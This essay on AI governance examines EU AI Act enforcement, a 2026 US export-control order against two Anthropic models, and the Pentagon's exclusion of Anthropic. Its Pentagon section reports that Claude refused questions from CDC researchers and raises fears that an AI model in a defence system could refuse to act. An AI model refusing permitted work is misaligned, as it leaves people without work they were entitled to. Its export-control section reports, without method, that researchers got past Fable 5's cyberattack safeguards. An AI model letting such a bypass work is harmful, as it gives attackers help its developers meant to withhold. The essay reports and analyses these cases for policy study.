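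One argument for dialogue is that officials depend on a developer's engineers, who will explain more in a technical meeting than its lawyers will put in a formal reply. Another is that the AI Office is short of staff. According to Soares, it had 145 in July 2026, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. A single contested fine could occupy many of them for years. Touzet argues that the shortage is instead a reason for the office to pick a few important targets and pursue them properly.

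Fining American companies also carries a political risk. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Officials might reasonably hesitate to provoke tariffs over a late document. But if they appear too frightened ever to fine a large American developer, the dialogues will put much less pressure on developers.

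Some of the best evidence on what inspectors achieve comes from workplace safety. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) studied California, where the state's safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. They compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar, eligible ones that the agency had not chosen. Random selection matters because inspectors usually go where accidents have just happened, and accident rates there often fall even without an inspection. Levine and colleagues counted injuries from insurance claims because an inspection can make a company record its injuries more carefully and so appear more dangerous.

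Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Levine and colleagues found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales or made companies more likely to close. The inspectors could impose fines, so the study cannot separate the effect of penalties from that of pointing out hazards. It does suggest that inspections can help even when no accident has prompted them.

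That supports Touzet's advice not to wait for an incident, but it is weak evidence on whether the Commission should impose large fines. The comparison with AI is also loose. A safety inspector can recognize an unguarded saw, but experts still disagree about how to tell whether a model is dangerous. Researchers also couldn't easily repeat the study on a handful of frontier developers. The Act may make random testing harder too, because the AI Office can test a model to check compliance only after the information it has gathered proves insufficient. To select models at random, it would have to use its separate power to investigate systemic risks.

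### A developer's right to be heard

Developers have two sets of procedural rights, depending on what the Commission wants to do. For measures such as a withdrawal, the Act borrows from EU law on ordinary products, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* shows. Under *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), authorities must give a company at least ten working days to respond before they take a measure. They must also state the exact grounds for it and tell the company how to challenge it. If the matter is too urgent to wait, they must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure. American courts have drawn a similar distinction, allowing officials to seize a yacht without a prior hearing but not a house.

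Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written answer of up to 50 pages, excluding annexes of evidence. The rules do not provide for an oral hearing. The minimum time to respond is therefore longer for a fine than for a withdrawal, even though losing the European market could cost a developer far more.

Once the developer has the preliminary findings, it can see every document they mention, with confidential passages removed. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may normally see the rest of the file without redactions, and they may not share it with the developer. This protects rivals' secrets, but it also keeps the unredacted file from the developer's own staff, who usually know the most about the model. The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each investigative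 step restarts that period, up to a maximum of ten years plus any time the case spends in court.

The Commission both investigates and decides the case, so a developer has to go to court for a neutral decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union can review all the Commission's decisions under the Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. Its powers are widest over fines, which it can cancel, reduce or increase. It can also annul an unlawful withdrawal order, but the order stays in force during the case unless the developer asks for a suspension and gets one. Without a suspension, the developer's customers may have moved to a competitor by the time it wins. Even so, the developer would have a court to appeal to and published rules, unlike OpenAI with GPT-5.6.

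### Who can complain

Any natural or legal person who has grounds to think that someone has broken the Act may complain, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85 Right to Lodge a Complaint with a Market Surveillance Authority*. Unlike a claimant in a US federal court, the complainant does not have to show a personal injury. The AI Office handles these complaints only when they concern AI systems it directly supervises, such as a chatbot from the developer of the underlying model. According to the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, people cannot use this route to report breaches of the rules for models.

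Those complaints go through a separate channel under Article 89, open only to downstream providers, the businesses that build AI systems on someone else's model. A novelist who suspects a developer of hiding its training data cannot use this channel, nor can a campaign group that thinks a developer has skipped its safety tests. They can still write to the Commission, as the campaigners did, but have no formal status in the case. If a downstream provider's complaint leads to proceedings, the Commission must let that business give its views before closing them without a fine.

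Few businesses may want to use this right, because a downstream provider has to give its name and depends on the developer it is accusing. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* points out that the developer can get access to the complaint when defending itself, and that the Commission keeps the personal data in the file for ten years after closing it.

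The AI Office also runs a whistleblower tool that lets people who work with AI developers send documents and answer officials' follow-up questions anonymously through a secure inbox. It may be more useful than either complaint route, because employees are likely to know about skipped tests or missing documents long before a customer does.

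## The 2026 export-control order against two Anthropic models

In June 2026 Anthropic switched off two models within hours of receiving a private letter from the US Commerce Department, which had imposed export controls on them. The department lifted the controls 18 days later, after Anthropic had strengthened a safeguard and promised closer cooperation. In the EU, a developer normally gets time to respond before it has to withdraw a model.

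### From release to shutdown and back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which the company described as better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards meant to block requests that could help a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. US and British government testers had helped look for weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. A person close to Anthropic said the US government had approved the release, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Miami Herald, 2026), a Reuters report.

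Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around some of those safeguards, and the White House learned of it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls with senior officials that the bypass was narrow. According to a source cited in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), Anthropic got 90 minutes to pull its newest model and had heard nothing about a national security threat before then.

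At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign national anywhere could use either model. This included foreign employees at Anthropic's offices in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance.

The letter did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models worldwide that night. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that customers do not state their nationality when they register and can easily disguise their location. Even if Anthropic had verified every customer's nationality, an American could have forwarded the models' answers to someone abroad.

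Anthropic's engineers met officials almost daily over the next two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The list covered more than 100 US institutions, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). Fable 5 remained under the controls. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

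On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day. His letter, quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, recorded three undertakings by Anthropic:

- to look for security risks in the models and address them;
- to "work diligently" with the government on protocols, standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models;
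- to inform the government of any malicious activity.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sets out the company's commitments in more detail. Anthropic promised to give officials early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards for those models. It also promised to report serious bypasses of safeguards quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work with other developers towards a voluntary security standard. It acknowledged that it was already doing some of this work.

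### How dangerous was the bypass?

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might gain access to the models. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said publicly that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the bypass, that officials had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. In his view, Anthropic had put a consumer product ahead of safety. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who also blamed the company's reaction for the controls.

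The underlying worry was reasonable. If the bypass had unlocked everything Mythos 5 could do, anyone with a Fable 5 account would have had a tool that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general sale.

Anthropic replied that the bypass had unlocked very little. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, said that the demonstration it had seen revealed a few minor software flaws, all already known. On 30 June the company added that in one case Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. But every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

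The comparison with weaker models is the best evidence on either side. If an attacker could get the same help from a model that stayed on sale, withdrawing Fable 5 achieved little. But the evidence comes from Anthropic, which has the most to gain from it, and the government has not published tests that confirm or contradict it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing centre. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both were extremely strong. If so, the matter could probably have waited a few days.

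The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic had a fair chance to fix the problem, though their accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Reuters reported that the administration first contacted the company on the Friday of the letter, so the request, the refusal and the order probably all came within a day. Amodei may well have declined to withdraw the model while disputing that anything serious was wrong with it.

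### What an "is informed" letter is

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of products and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. Ordinarily, a company checks a public list to find out whether it needs a licence. BIS can instead send an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that a particular export needs a licence, effective immediately.

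BIS has fairly regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The letters have often come shortly before broader, public restrictions. The letter to Anthropic was unusual because it covered every foreign national in the world.

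Lutnick relied on two provisions:

1. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations allows BIS to require a licence for "specific exports" when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. The version published by BIS names China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia and Venezuela, and adds two groups of embargoed countries. A company can apply for a licence, but BIS starts from a presumption that it will refuse.
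2. Section 4817(b)(1), part of the 2018 act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) normally requires US agencies to publish a proposed rule, take comments on it and give reasons for the final version. People harmed by the result can usually ask a court to review it under the same act. Congress exempted the Commerce Department's export-control functions from these provisions (U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure*, 2024), so BIS can send a binding letter with no warning and no published explanation.

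Secrecy can help officials stop a shipment of chips, because a buyer who saw a public proposal could rush to complete the purchase. It is harder to justify for an online service that, by Anthropic's account, has hundreds of millions of users, because they would notice almost immediately that the service was gone.

### Is using a model over the internet an export?

For the order to be lawful under section 744.22(b), three things have to be true:

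1. The models are items that the export rules cover.
2. A company exports or "releases" a model when it lets a foreigner use it over the internet.
3. The risk that the model will reach foreign military intelligence justifies a licence requirement for every foreign national.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, University of Minnesota law professor Rozenshtein (2026) argued that the order had a "facially plausible" legal framework, and considered separately what the government might be trying to control. Rozenshtein was writing on 15 June, before the letter became public.

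Export law applies most clearly to the model weights, since they are the technology itself. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would affect only the company's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to fix the safeguards. The government might also control dangerous answers, since the regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. Rozenshtein was much less sure that using a model remotely is itself an export. A ban on all foreign access would therefore have to rest on the claim that the safeguards were too weak to stop the models from giving dangerous answers.

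That is a limited defence of the order, since it depends on the point that Anthropic and the government disputed. It became weaker when Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, points out that Lutnick imposed the licence requirement on the models themselves, not on particular answers, and did not identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone develop. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes the same omission and adds that the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

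The Harvard essay's main objection is that answering a user's question does not "release" the technology behind the model. When a foreign engineer reads controlled source code in California, that is a release, and it counts under the rules as an export to the engineer's home country. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 sees the answer but not the weights, architecture or code. BIS has said that merely potential access to technology is not a release.

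BIS's advice on cloud services also supports the critics. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes a 2014 opinion in which BIS concluded that letting customers use software online without downloading it does not export the software to them. The opinion dealt with one set of facts, so BIS could argue that a model able to write attack code is different, but it would still need to explain why that difference makes an answer from the model an export of the model.

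Distillation may be the government's best explanation. A foreign rival can distill a model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers, which does move some of the original's abilities abroad. Anthropic itself has complained of Chinese companies doing this. The Harvard essay responds with an analogy to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet the rules do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The analogy is good, but it rests on BIS's choice to exclude object code. BIS could choose differently for AI models, though it had not done so in any published rule when Lutnick sent the letter.

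The worldwide scope is also difficult to defend. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for fearing that foreign military intelligence could use them, but calls it unprecedented to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or use. The government could answer that section 744.22(b) covers diversion, such as a Russian officer opening an account through someone in Canada. But a requirement that covers almost everyone outside the United States is hard to describe as one for "specific exports".

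Section 4817 raises a separate problem. According to the text on FindLaw, it allows controls on technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with a public comment period. In a letter of 18 June published by Representative Liccardo's office (2026), two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick whether his department had followed that process. Kessler later testified that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, because "is informed" letters do not require the same approvals as licences. His testimony addressed the order's approval but not the earlier step of identifying the technology. Unless the government had already identified models like these in some other way, its use of section 4817 looks doubtful.

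Section 4817 also bars controls on certain "informational materials", a category that another statute protects from economic sanctions. The Harvard essay says that the export regulations lack this limit, but it does apply to controls imposed under section 4817. It is unsettled whether a model or its answers count as informational materials, and an Anthropic customer has raised the question in a lawsuit.

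### The limits of judicial review

Anthropic had a formal order to challenge, which OpenAI did not have with GPT-5.6. But the exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) would have made Anthropic's claim much weaker than those companies can usually bring against a federal agency.

The leading example is a 2022 ruling about Changji Esquel, a textile company in Xinjiang. The Commerce Department had found that the company used forced labour and put it on a list of foreign companies that generally may not receive American exports. Changji argued that the act directed the department to list companies that threatened national security in particular ways, such as through weapons or terrorism, and that human rights abuses were not among them.

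Because Congress had excluded review under the APA, Changji had to show that the department had acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers. Katsas (2022), in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo*, wrote for the federal appeals court in Washington that misreading the law was not enough. The department must have plainly exceeded its powers and broken a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory". Courts also give officials extra deference on national security. Such claims rarely succeed, and Katsas quoted an earlier description of them as "essentially a Hail Mary pass". Changji lost, partly because a catch-all clause lets the department take other necessary action that the law does not prohibit.

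Under this test, several of the best objections to the Anthropic order might fail even if they are right. The arguments about releases, object code and the listed countries mostly concern BIS's own regulations, and Katsas doubted that an agency acts *ultra vires* when it breaks its own regulations. Critics also point out that in January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS lacks that power now. Changji had also relied on a pending bill, but the court gave that argument no weight.

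Objections based on section 4817 have a better chance because Congress wrote that section. It clearly states that the secretary "may not" control the protected materials. But the claimant would first have to persuade a court that the model is protected material. Even then, the government could rely on section 744.22(b) or the catch-all clause.

Anthropic could also have argued that the order violated its constitutional right to due process, since the exemption covers only the APA. The ruling on Changji did not decide that company's due process claim. Under the three factors from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, Anthropic would have had a good case for a prompt hearing. Losing its newest product was costly, and the risk of a mistake was high because the order depended on a disputed technical comparison. The government could reply that a serious cyberattack might happen within hours, so it had to act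 before holding a hearing. That would justify the timing of the order, but not the lack of a formal hearing afterwards.

Anthropic argued its case in calls before the letter and meetings after it, but to the administration that imposed the order rather than to a neutral decision-maker. On the night of the shutdown, it had received only a spoken account of the evidence, and no rule set a deadline for reconsidering the order.

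In 1991 the Administrative Conference, a federal body that advises on agency procedure, called the same exemption in an earlier export law unnecessary and recommended repealing it. The Conference proposed arranging court review to burden foreign policy as little as possible. Congress nevertheless included an exemption in the 2018 act.

### No stated standard

Lutnick named a category of risk, foreign military intelligence, but did not say what Anthropic had done to create it or what would remove it, which left others to guess why the order was issued. Most reports attributed it to Amazon's findings, but the Washington Examiner attributed it to fears that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations. A developer needs to know which of these problems it is supposed to fix.

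Other developers had even less information. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the rule of law requires the government to make its rules known in advance and to treat like cases alike. If Anthropic's tests are right, several models on sale could do what Fable 5 had done, yet the government reportedly had no plans to restrict them. Some commentators suspected that officials were punishing Anthropic, which was already in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. A more innocent explanation is that a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards could matter more because the model was more capable. Without published reasons, outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

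The R Street Institute also accuses the administration of imposing the kind of preclearance that its June executive order disclaimed. This is a fair complaint about policy but a weak legal argument, because the executive order left export-control powers in place.

Officials had a more open option. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features of a model that concern it and publish a control in a holding category for newly restricted items, so that every developer would know where the threshold was. The control would take longer to prepare than a letter, but BIS could use a letter in the meantime.

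On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Five senators made a similar demand on 3 August, in a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026). They asked the administration what notice companies would get and how companies could submit technical evidence and appeal.

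### Enforcement or negotiation under pressure?

With the order, Lutnick got two models withdrawn in an evening, because Anthropic has its offices and executives in the United States and could not risk prosecution. European authorities, by contrast, have spent years trying to collect fines from Clearview. By the end of the month, Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases.

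Lutnick's letter imposed a new rule on Anthropic and did not accuse the company of breaking an existing one, so the order was not enforcement in the ordinary sense. Its success therefore depends on how much danger it removed, and Anthropic's evidence suggests that it removed little. The new filter also wrongly blocks more harmless requests during routine programming.

Organisations that used Mythos 5 to defend their networks lost access to it for two weeks. The senators warned that customers who cannot rely on American models will turn to Chinese ones, and noted that one Chinese AI lab's share price roughly doubled after the shutdown. A single share price is weak evidence of such a shift, but a business that has built a product on a model has good reason to worry about suddenly losing access to it.

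The two sides then negotiated, with Anthropic under far more pressure than the government. It was losing business every day and had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Suing made little sense unless a judge was likely to act before the talks ended, and they took 18 days. The government also had reasons to settle. Rozenshtein thought a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry, and officials may not have wanted a court to examine their reading of the export rules.

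The outcome resembles a consent order, but outsiders can see and check much less of it. The FTC published Everalbum's order and could enforce it with penalties, whereas Anthropic's undertakings became public through its own blog post and a letter that Reuters saw. The undertakings contain no deadlines, and it would be hard to prove that a company had failed to "work diligently". They have force because Lutnick could send another letter.

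The episode fits an enforcement-first approach. Officials went from phone calls to nearly the top of the enforcement pyramid in a day, and negotiation and cooperation followed. They could have tried an intermediate step, such as giving Anthropic a few days to block the reported behaviour and imposing the licence requirement only if it missed the deadline. That would have given both sides time to test whether weaker models could do the same.

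Officials have since treated the order as a precedent. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, although no statute required such approval. At the July hearing, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process in the June executive order. Anthropic settled without suing, so the legal basis for that threat remains untested, and another developer would have to risk a shutdown to challenge it in court.

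## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic and the due process rulings

Anthropic did not sue over the June export-control letter, but it was already in court over an earlier dispute. In March 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, excluded Anthropic from its supply chain after the company refused to let the military use its AI model Claude for every lawful purpose. Two federal courts have since ruled on the exclusion and disagreed about whether Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before it took effect.

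### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance lawmakers had never considered. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

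On 24 February Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. In a social media post the next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate the company a supply chain risk, and that nobody who did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

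Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote a four-page risk assessment dated Monday 2 March, one working day after Hegseth's post. Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. Anthropic received them on 4 March, and the same day Michael emailed Amodei that he thought the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

### A ban on purchases

Hegseth relied on two procurement statutes. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which Congress passed in 2010, lets him exclude a supplier from the military's national security systems. Section 4713 of title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) and covers a wider range of technology. The Pentagon used section 4713 to order its staff to remove Claude from all its systems within 180 days and to bar contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

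These designations restrict what the government and its contractors buy but do not regulate AI in general, so Anthropic could still sell Claude to everyone else. Government lawyers conceded that the section 3252 designation did not stop military contractors from using Claude in other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, by the law firm Wiley. Hegseth's post went much further, but the government later admitted that no statute authorised a ban on all dealings with Anthropic.

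The dispute is still relevant to how governments control AI, because a large customer can use its purchases to change the terms on which a developer offers its models. A ban on using a model in government work can also reduce its use elsewhere. According to an article in the National Law Review, it is unclear whether the ban covers an accounting or personnel system that runs on Claude and only indirectly supports a military contract, and some contractors are likely to drop Anthropic entirely because of this uncertainty. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures, including Hegseth's wider ban, would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in revenue in 2026.

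### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued twice on 9 March. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a supplier excluded under FASCSA has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation and the two social media orders in a federal district court in California, where Judge Rita Lin ruled in its favour. Judge Gregory Katsas, who had also written the Changji Esquel ruling on export controls, wrote for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

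| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| **Decision** | 27 August 2026, Judge Lin | 25 September 2026, Judges Katsas and Rao, with Judge Henderson dissenting |
| **Statute** | Section 3252 | Section 4713 (FASCSA) |
| **Source of the risk** | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| **Conduct that creates the risk** | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" technology |
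| **Bad motive** | Required, and no evidence of it | Not required |
| **Retaliation for speech** | Yes | No |
| **Chance to respond before exclusion** | Required | Not required |
| **Result** | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld |

The two readings of the statutes are compatible. Katsas accepted that Lin could reasonably find no bad motive, but held that FASCSA does not require one. In his view, Anthropic manipulates how its product works by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. He had no reason to doubt that the company did so "with noble intentions", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

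The constitutional findings are much harder to reconcile. Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising the government, which violates the First Amendment. Michael's assessment lists the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown, and Hegseth accused it of "arrogance" in his post. Katsas, however, found no causal link between Anthropic's advocacy and its exclusion. He reasoned that the Pentagon had tolerated that advocacy for years and had kept negotiating after Amodei published essays calling for limits on AI.

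Part of the difference is that Lin also ruled on the social media posts, which contain the most hostile language. But given what Michael wrote, it is hard to believe that Anthropic's public statements played no part in the designations. The government has a better argument that it would have acted the same way without them, because Hegseth's ultimatum concerned a contract term and he carried out the threat when Anthropic rejected that term. Lin answered that the government had undercut this argument by telling her court that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract said. In that case, signing would not have removed the risk that supposedly justified the designation.

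### What notice Anthropic received

Anthropic learned of the exclusion, and of the reasons for it, in stages:

- **24 February:** Hegseth threatened the designation in person and gave Anthropic three days to accept the contract term.
- **27 February:** Trump and Hegseth announced the exclusion on social media.
- **4 March:** The formal notices arrived and took effect immediately. The section 3252 letter gave Anthropic 30 days to appeal to the department.
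- **19 March:** Anthropic received the written FASCSA determination, ten days after it had sued, according to the appeal brief of Anthropic (2026).
- **3 June:** The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation, as Foretek (2026), in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*, reported.

Anthropic had months to argue about the contract and three days' warning of the penalty, but it did not see the evidence that it was a security risk until the exclusion was in force. Before the courts ruled, only the department that had made the decision reconsidered it.

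Lin applied the three factors from *Mathews v. Eldridge* and held that this violated due process. The first factor is the private interest at stake. No company has a right to a government contract, but the Constitution protects a company when officials both damage its reputation and take away a legal right, which lawyers call "stigma-plus". The government had labelled Anthropic a danger to national security and taken away its right to be considered for federal work.

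Michael's warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation gave Lin an unusually clear example of the risk of error. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not dispute, that it could do neither. Once a copy of Claude is on the Pentagon's systems, it stays the same, and Anthropic cannot reach it or shut it down. A new version has to pass the Pentagon's tests before it replaces the old one. Michael repeated the warning in a declaration of 17 March but left it out of his next one a week later. A short exchange of letters before the designation could have cleared up the mistake.

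The remaining factor is the government's interest, which it claimed was urgent. Lin accepted that real urgency can justify acting first, such as when officials freeze a suspected terrorist group's money before anyone can move it. She saw nothing similar in this case, since the Pentagon had given itself six months to phase Claude out and Michael was still trying to sign a contract. Secrecy did not require acting first either, because the government later filed the whole record on the court's public docket.

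Katsas and Rao thought it was enough to let Anthropic respond after it was excluded, because the Pentagon had a legitimate need to act quickly and had promptly told the company of the exclusion, explained its reasons and let the company contest them, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The D.C. Circuit had already refused on 8 April to suspend the exclusion during the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

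Under FASCSA, a supplier normally gets notice and 30 days to respond before an exclusion, though the secretary can act first if an urgent national security interest requires it. Hegseth declared such an urgency. The majority still treated the missing steps as a failure to follow the statute, but a harmless one, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Anthropic's rehearing petition, described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, quotes the majority's reason that an earlier response "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision.

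That finding matters because the value of an early response depends on the chance that it would change the official's mind. Suppose a mistaken exclusion would cost a company $500 million before anyone corrected it, and an early response has a 10% chance of changing the official's mind. Letting the company respond early is then worth $50 million on average, and the government should do so unless waiting would probably do more harm than that. If the chance is zero, even slight harm from waiting outweighs the benefit.

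The majority had some basis for putting the chance that a hearing would change Hegseth's mind near zero. He knew that Anthropic would not accept the term, and no technical explanation would change that. But the technical claim had been the main danger in Michael's assessment, and Hegseth decided before Anthropic could rebut it. An official who has publicly announced that his decision "is final" will also seem unlikely to change his mind. If courts treat that as proof that a hearing would have been useless, officials who are unwilling to listen will have less need to hold one.

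### Ralls and access to the evidence

The D.C. Circuit had required more in 2014, in *Ralls v. CFIUS*. Ralls was an American company with two Chinese owners that had bought wind farm projects in Oregon near airspace used by the US Navy. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviewed the purchase for security risks, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the projects. Ralls had presented its case to the committee without knowing what evidence it had to answer. The court held that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence, but not the classified evidence, and let it respond before the president decided.

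Like Ralls, Anthropic had talked to officials at length without seeing the case against it. But Ralls already owned the wind farms, whereas Anthropic mostly stood to lose future sales, and governments have more freedom as customers than as regulators. The Pentagon was also using Claude during a conflict, while Ralls's projects could wait for an exchange of documents.

The D.C. Circuit's Hesai ruling, issued on 18 August 2026, five weeks before Anthropic lost, is harder to distinguish from Anthropic's case. The Pentagon had put Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, on a list of "Chinese military companies". The court held that Hesai should have received notice, the unclassified material and a chance to answer in writing beforehand, because the government had shown no particular need for haste. Lin relied on that decision and saw no principled reason to treat Anthropic differently. Hesai's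 win was limited, since the court left the label in place while the Pentagon reconsidered it. Even so, it is odd that a Chinese company was entitled to respond in advance when an American one was not.

Urgency is the obvious distinction. The 180-day deadline for removing Claude does not disprove it, because taking software out of military systems safely can take months, and that may be a reason to start at once. But because the Pentagon was the user, if it feared that Claude would fail in a particular weapons system, it could stop using Claude there the same day and still give Anthropic 30 days to answer before labelling the company. In the case of the Hawaiian house, the Supreme Court asked whether milder measures would have been enough, and it would have been useful to ask that here.

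Weighing the Mathews factors will produce different results for other AI companies, depending largely on why the government acted. If officials claim that a developer can secretly control its model, or that a safeguard has failed, the developer probably knows more than they do, and a few days of written argument could prevent a damaging mistake. If officials object to something the developer openly refuses to do, its response is less likely to change their decision. The case for acting before hearing from the developer is strongest when a model could cause serious harm within days and no temporary restriction would prevent it.

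### The government's best case

Commanders need software that reliably follows instructions, and Anthropic had given the Pentagon some grounds for doubt. Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. There had also been a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred using Claude in an overseas operation, which media reports identified as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" would "fail to engage". The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that Hegseth's judgment only had to be reasonable, and that the court resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

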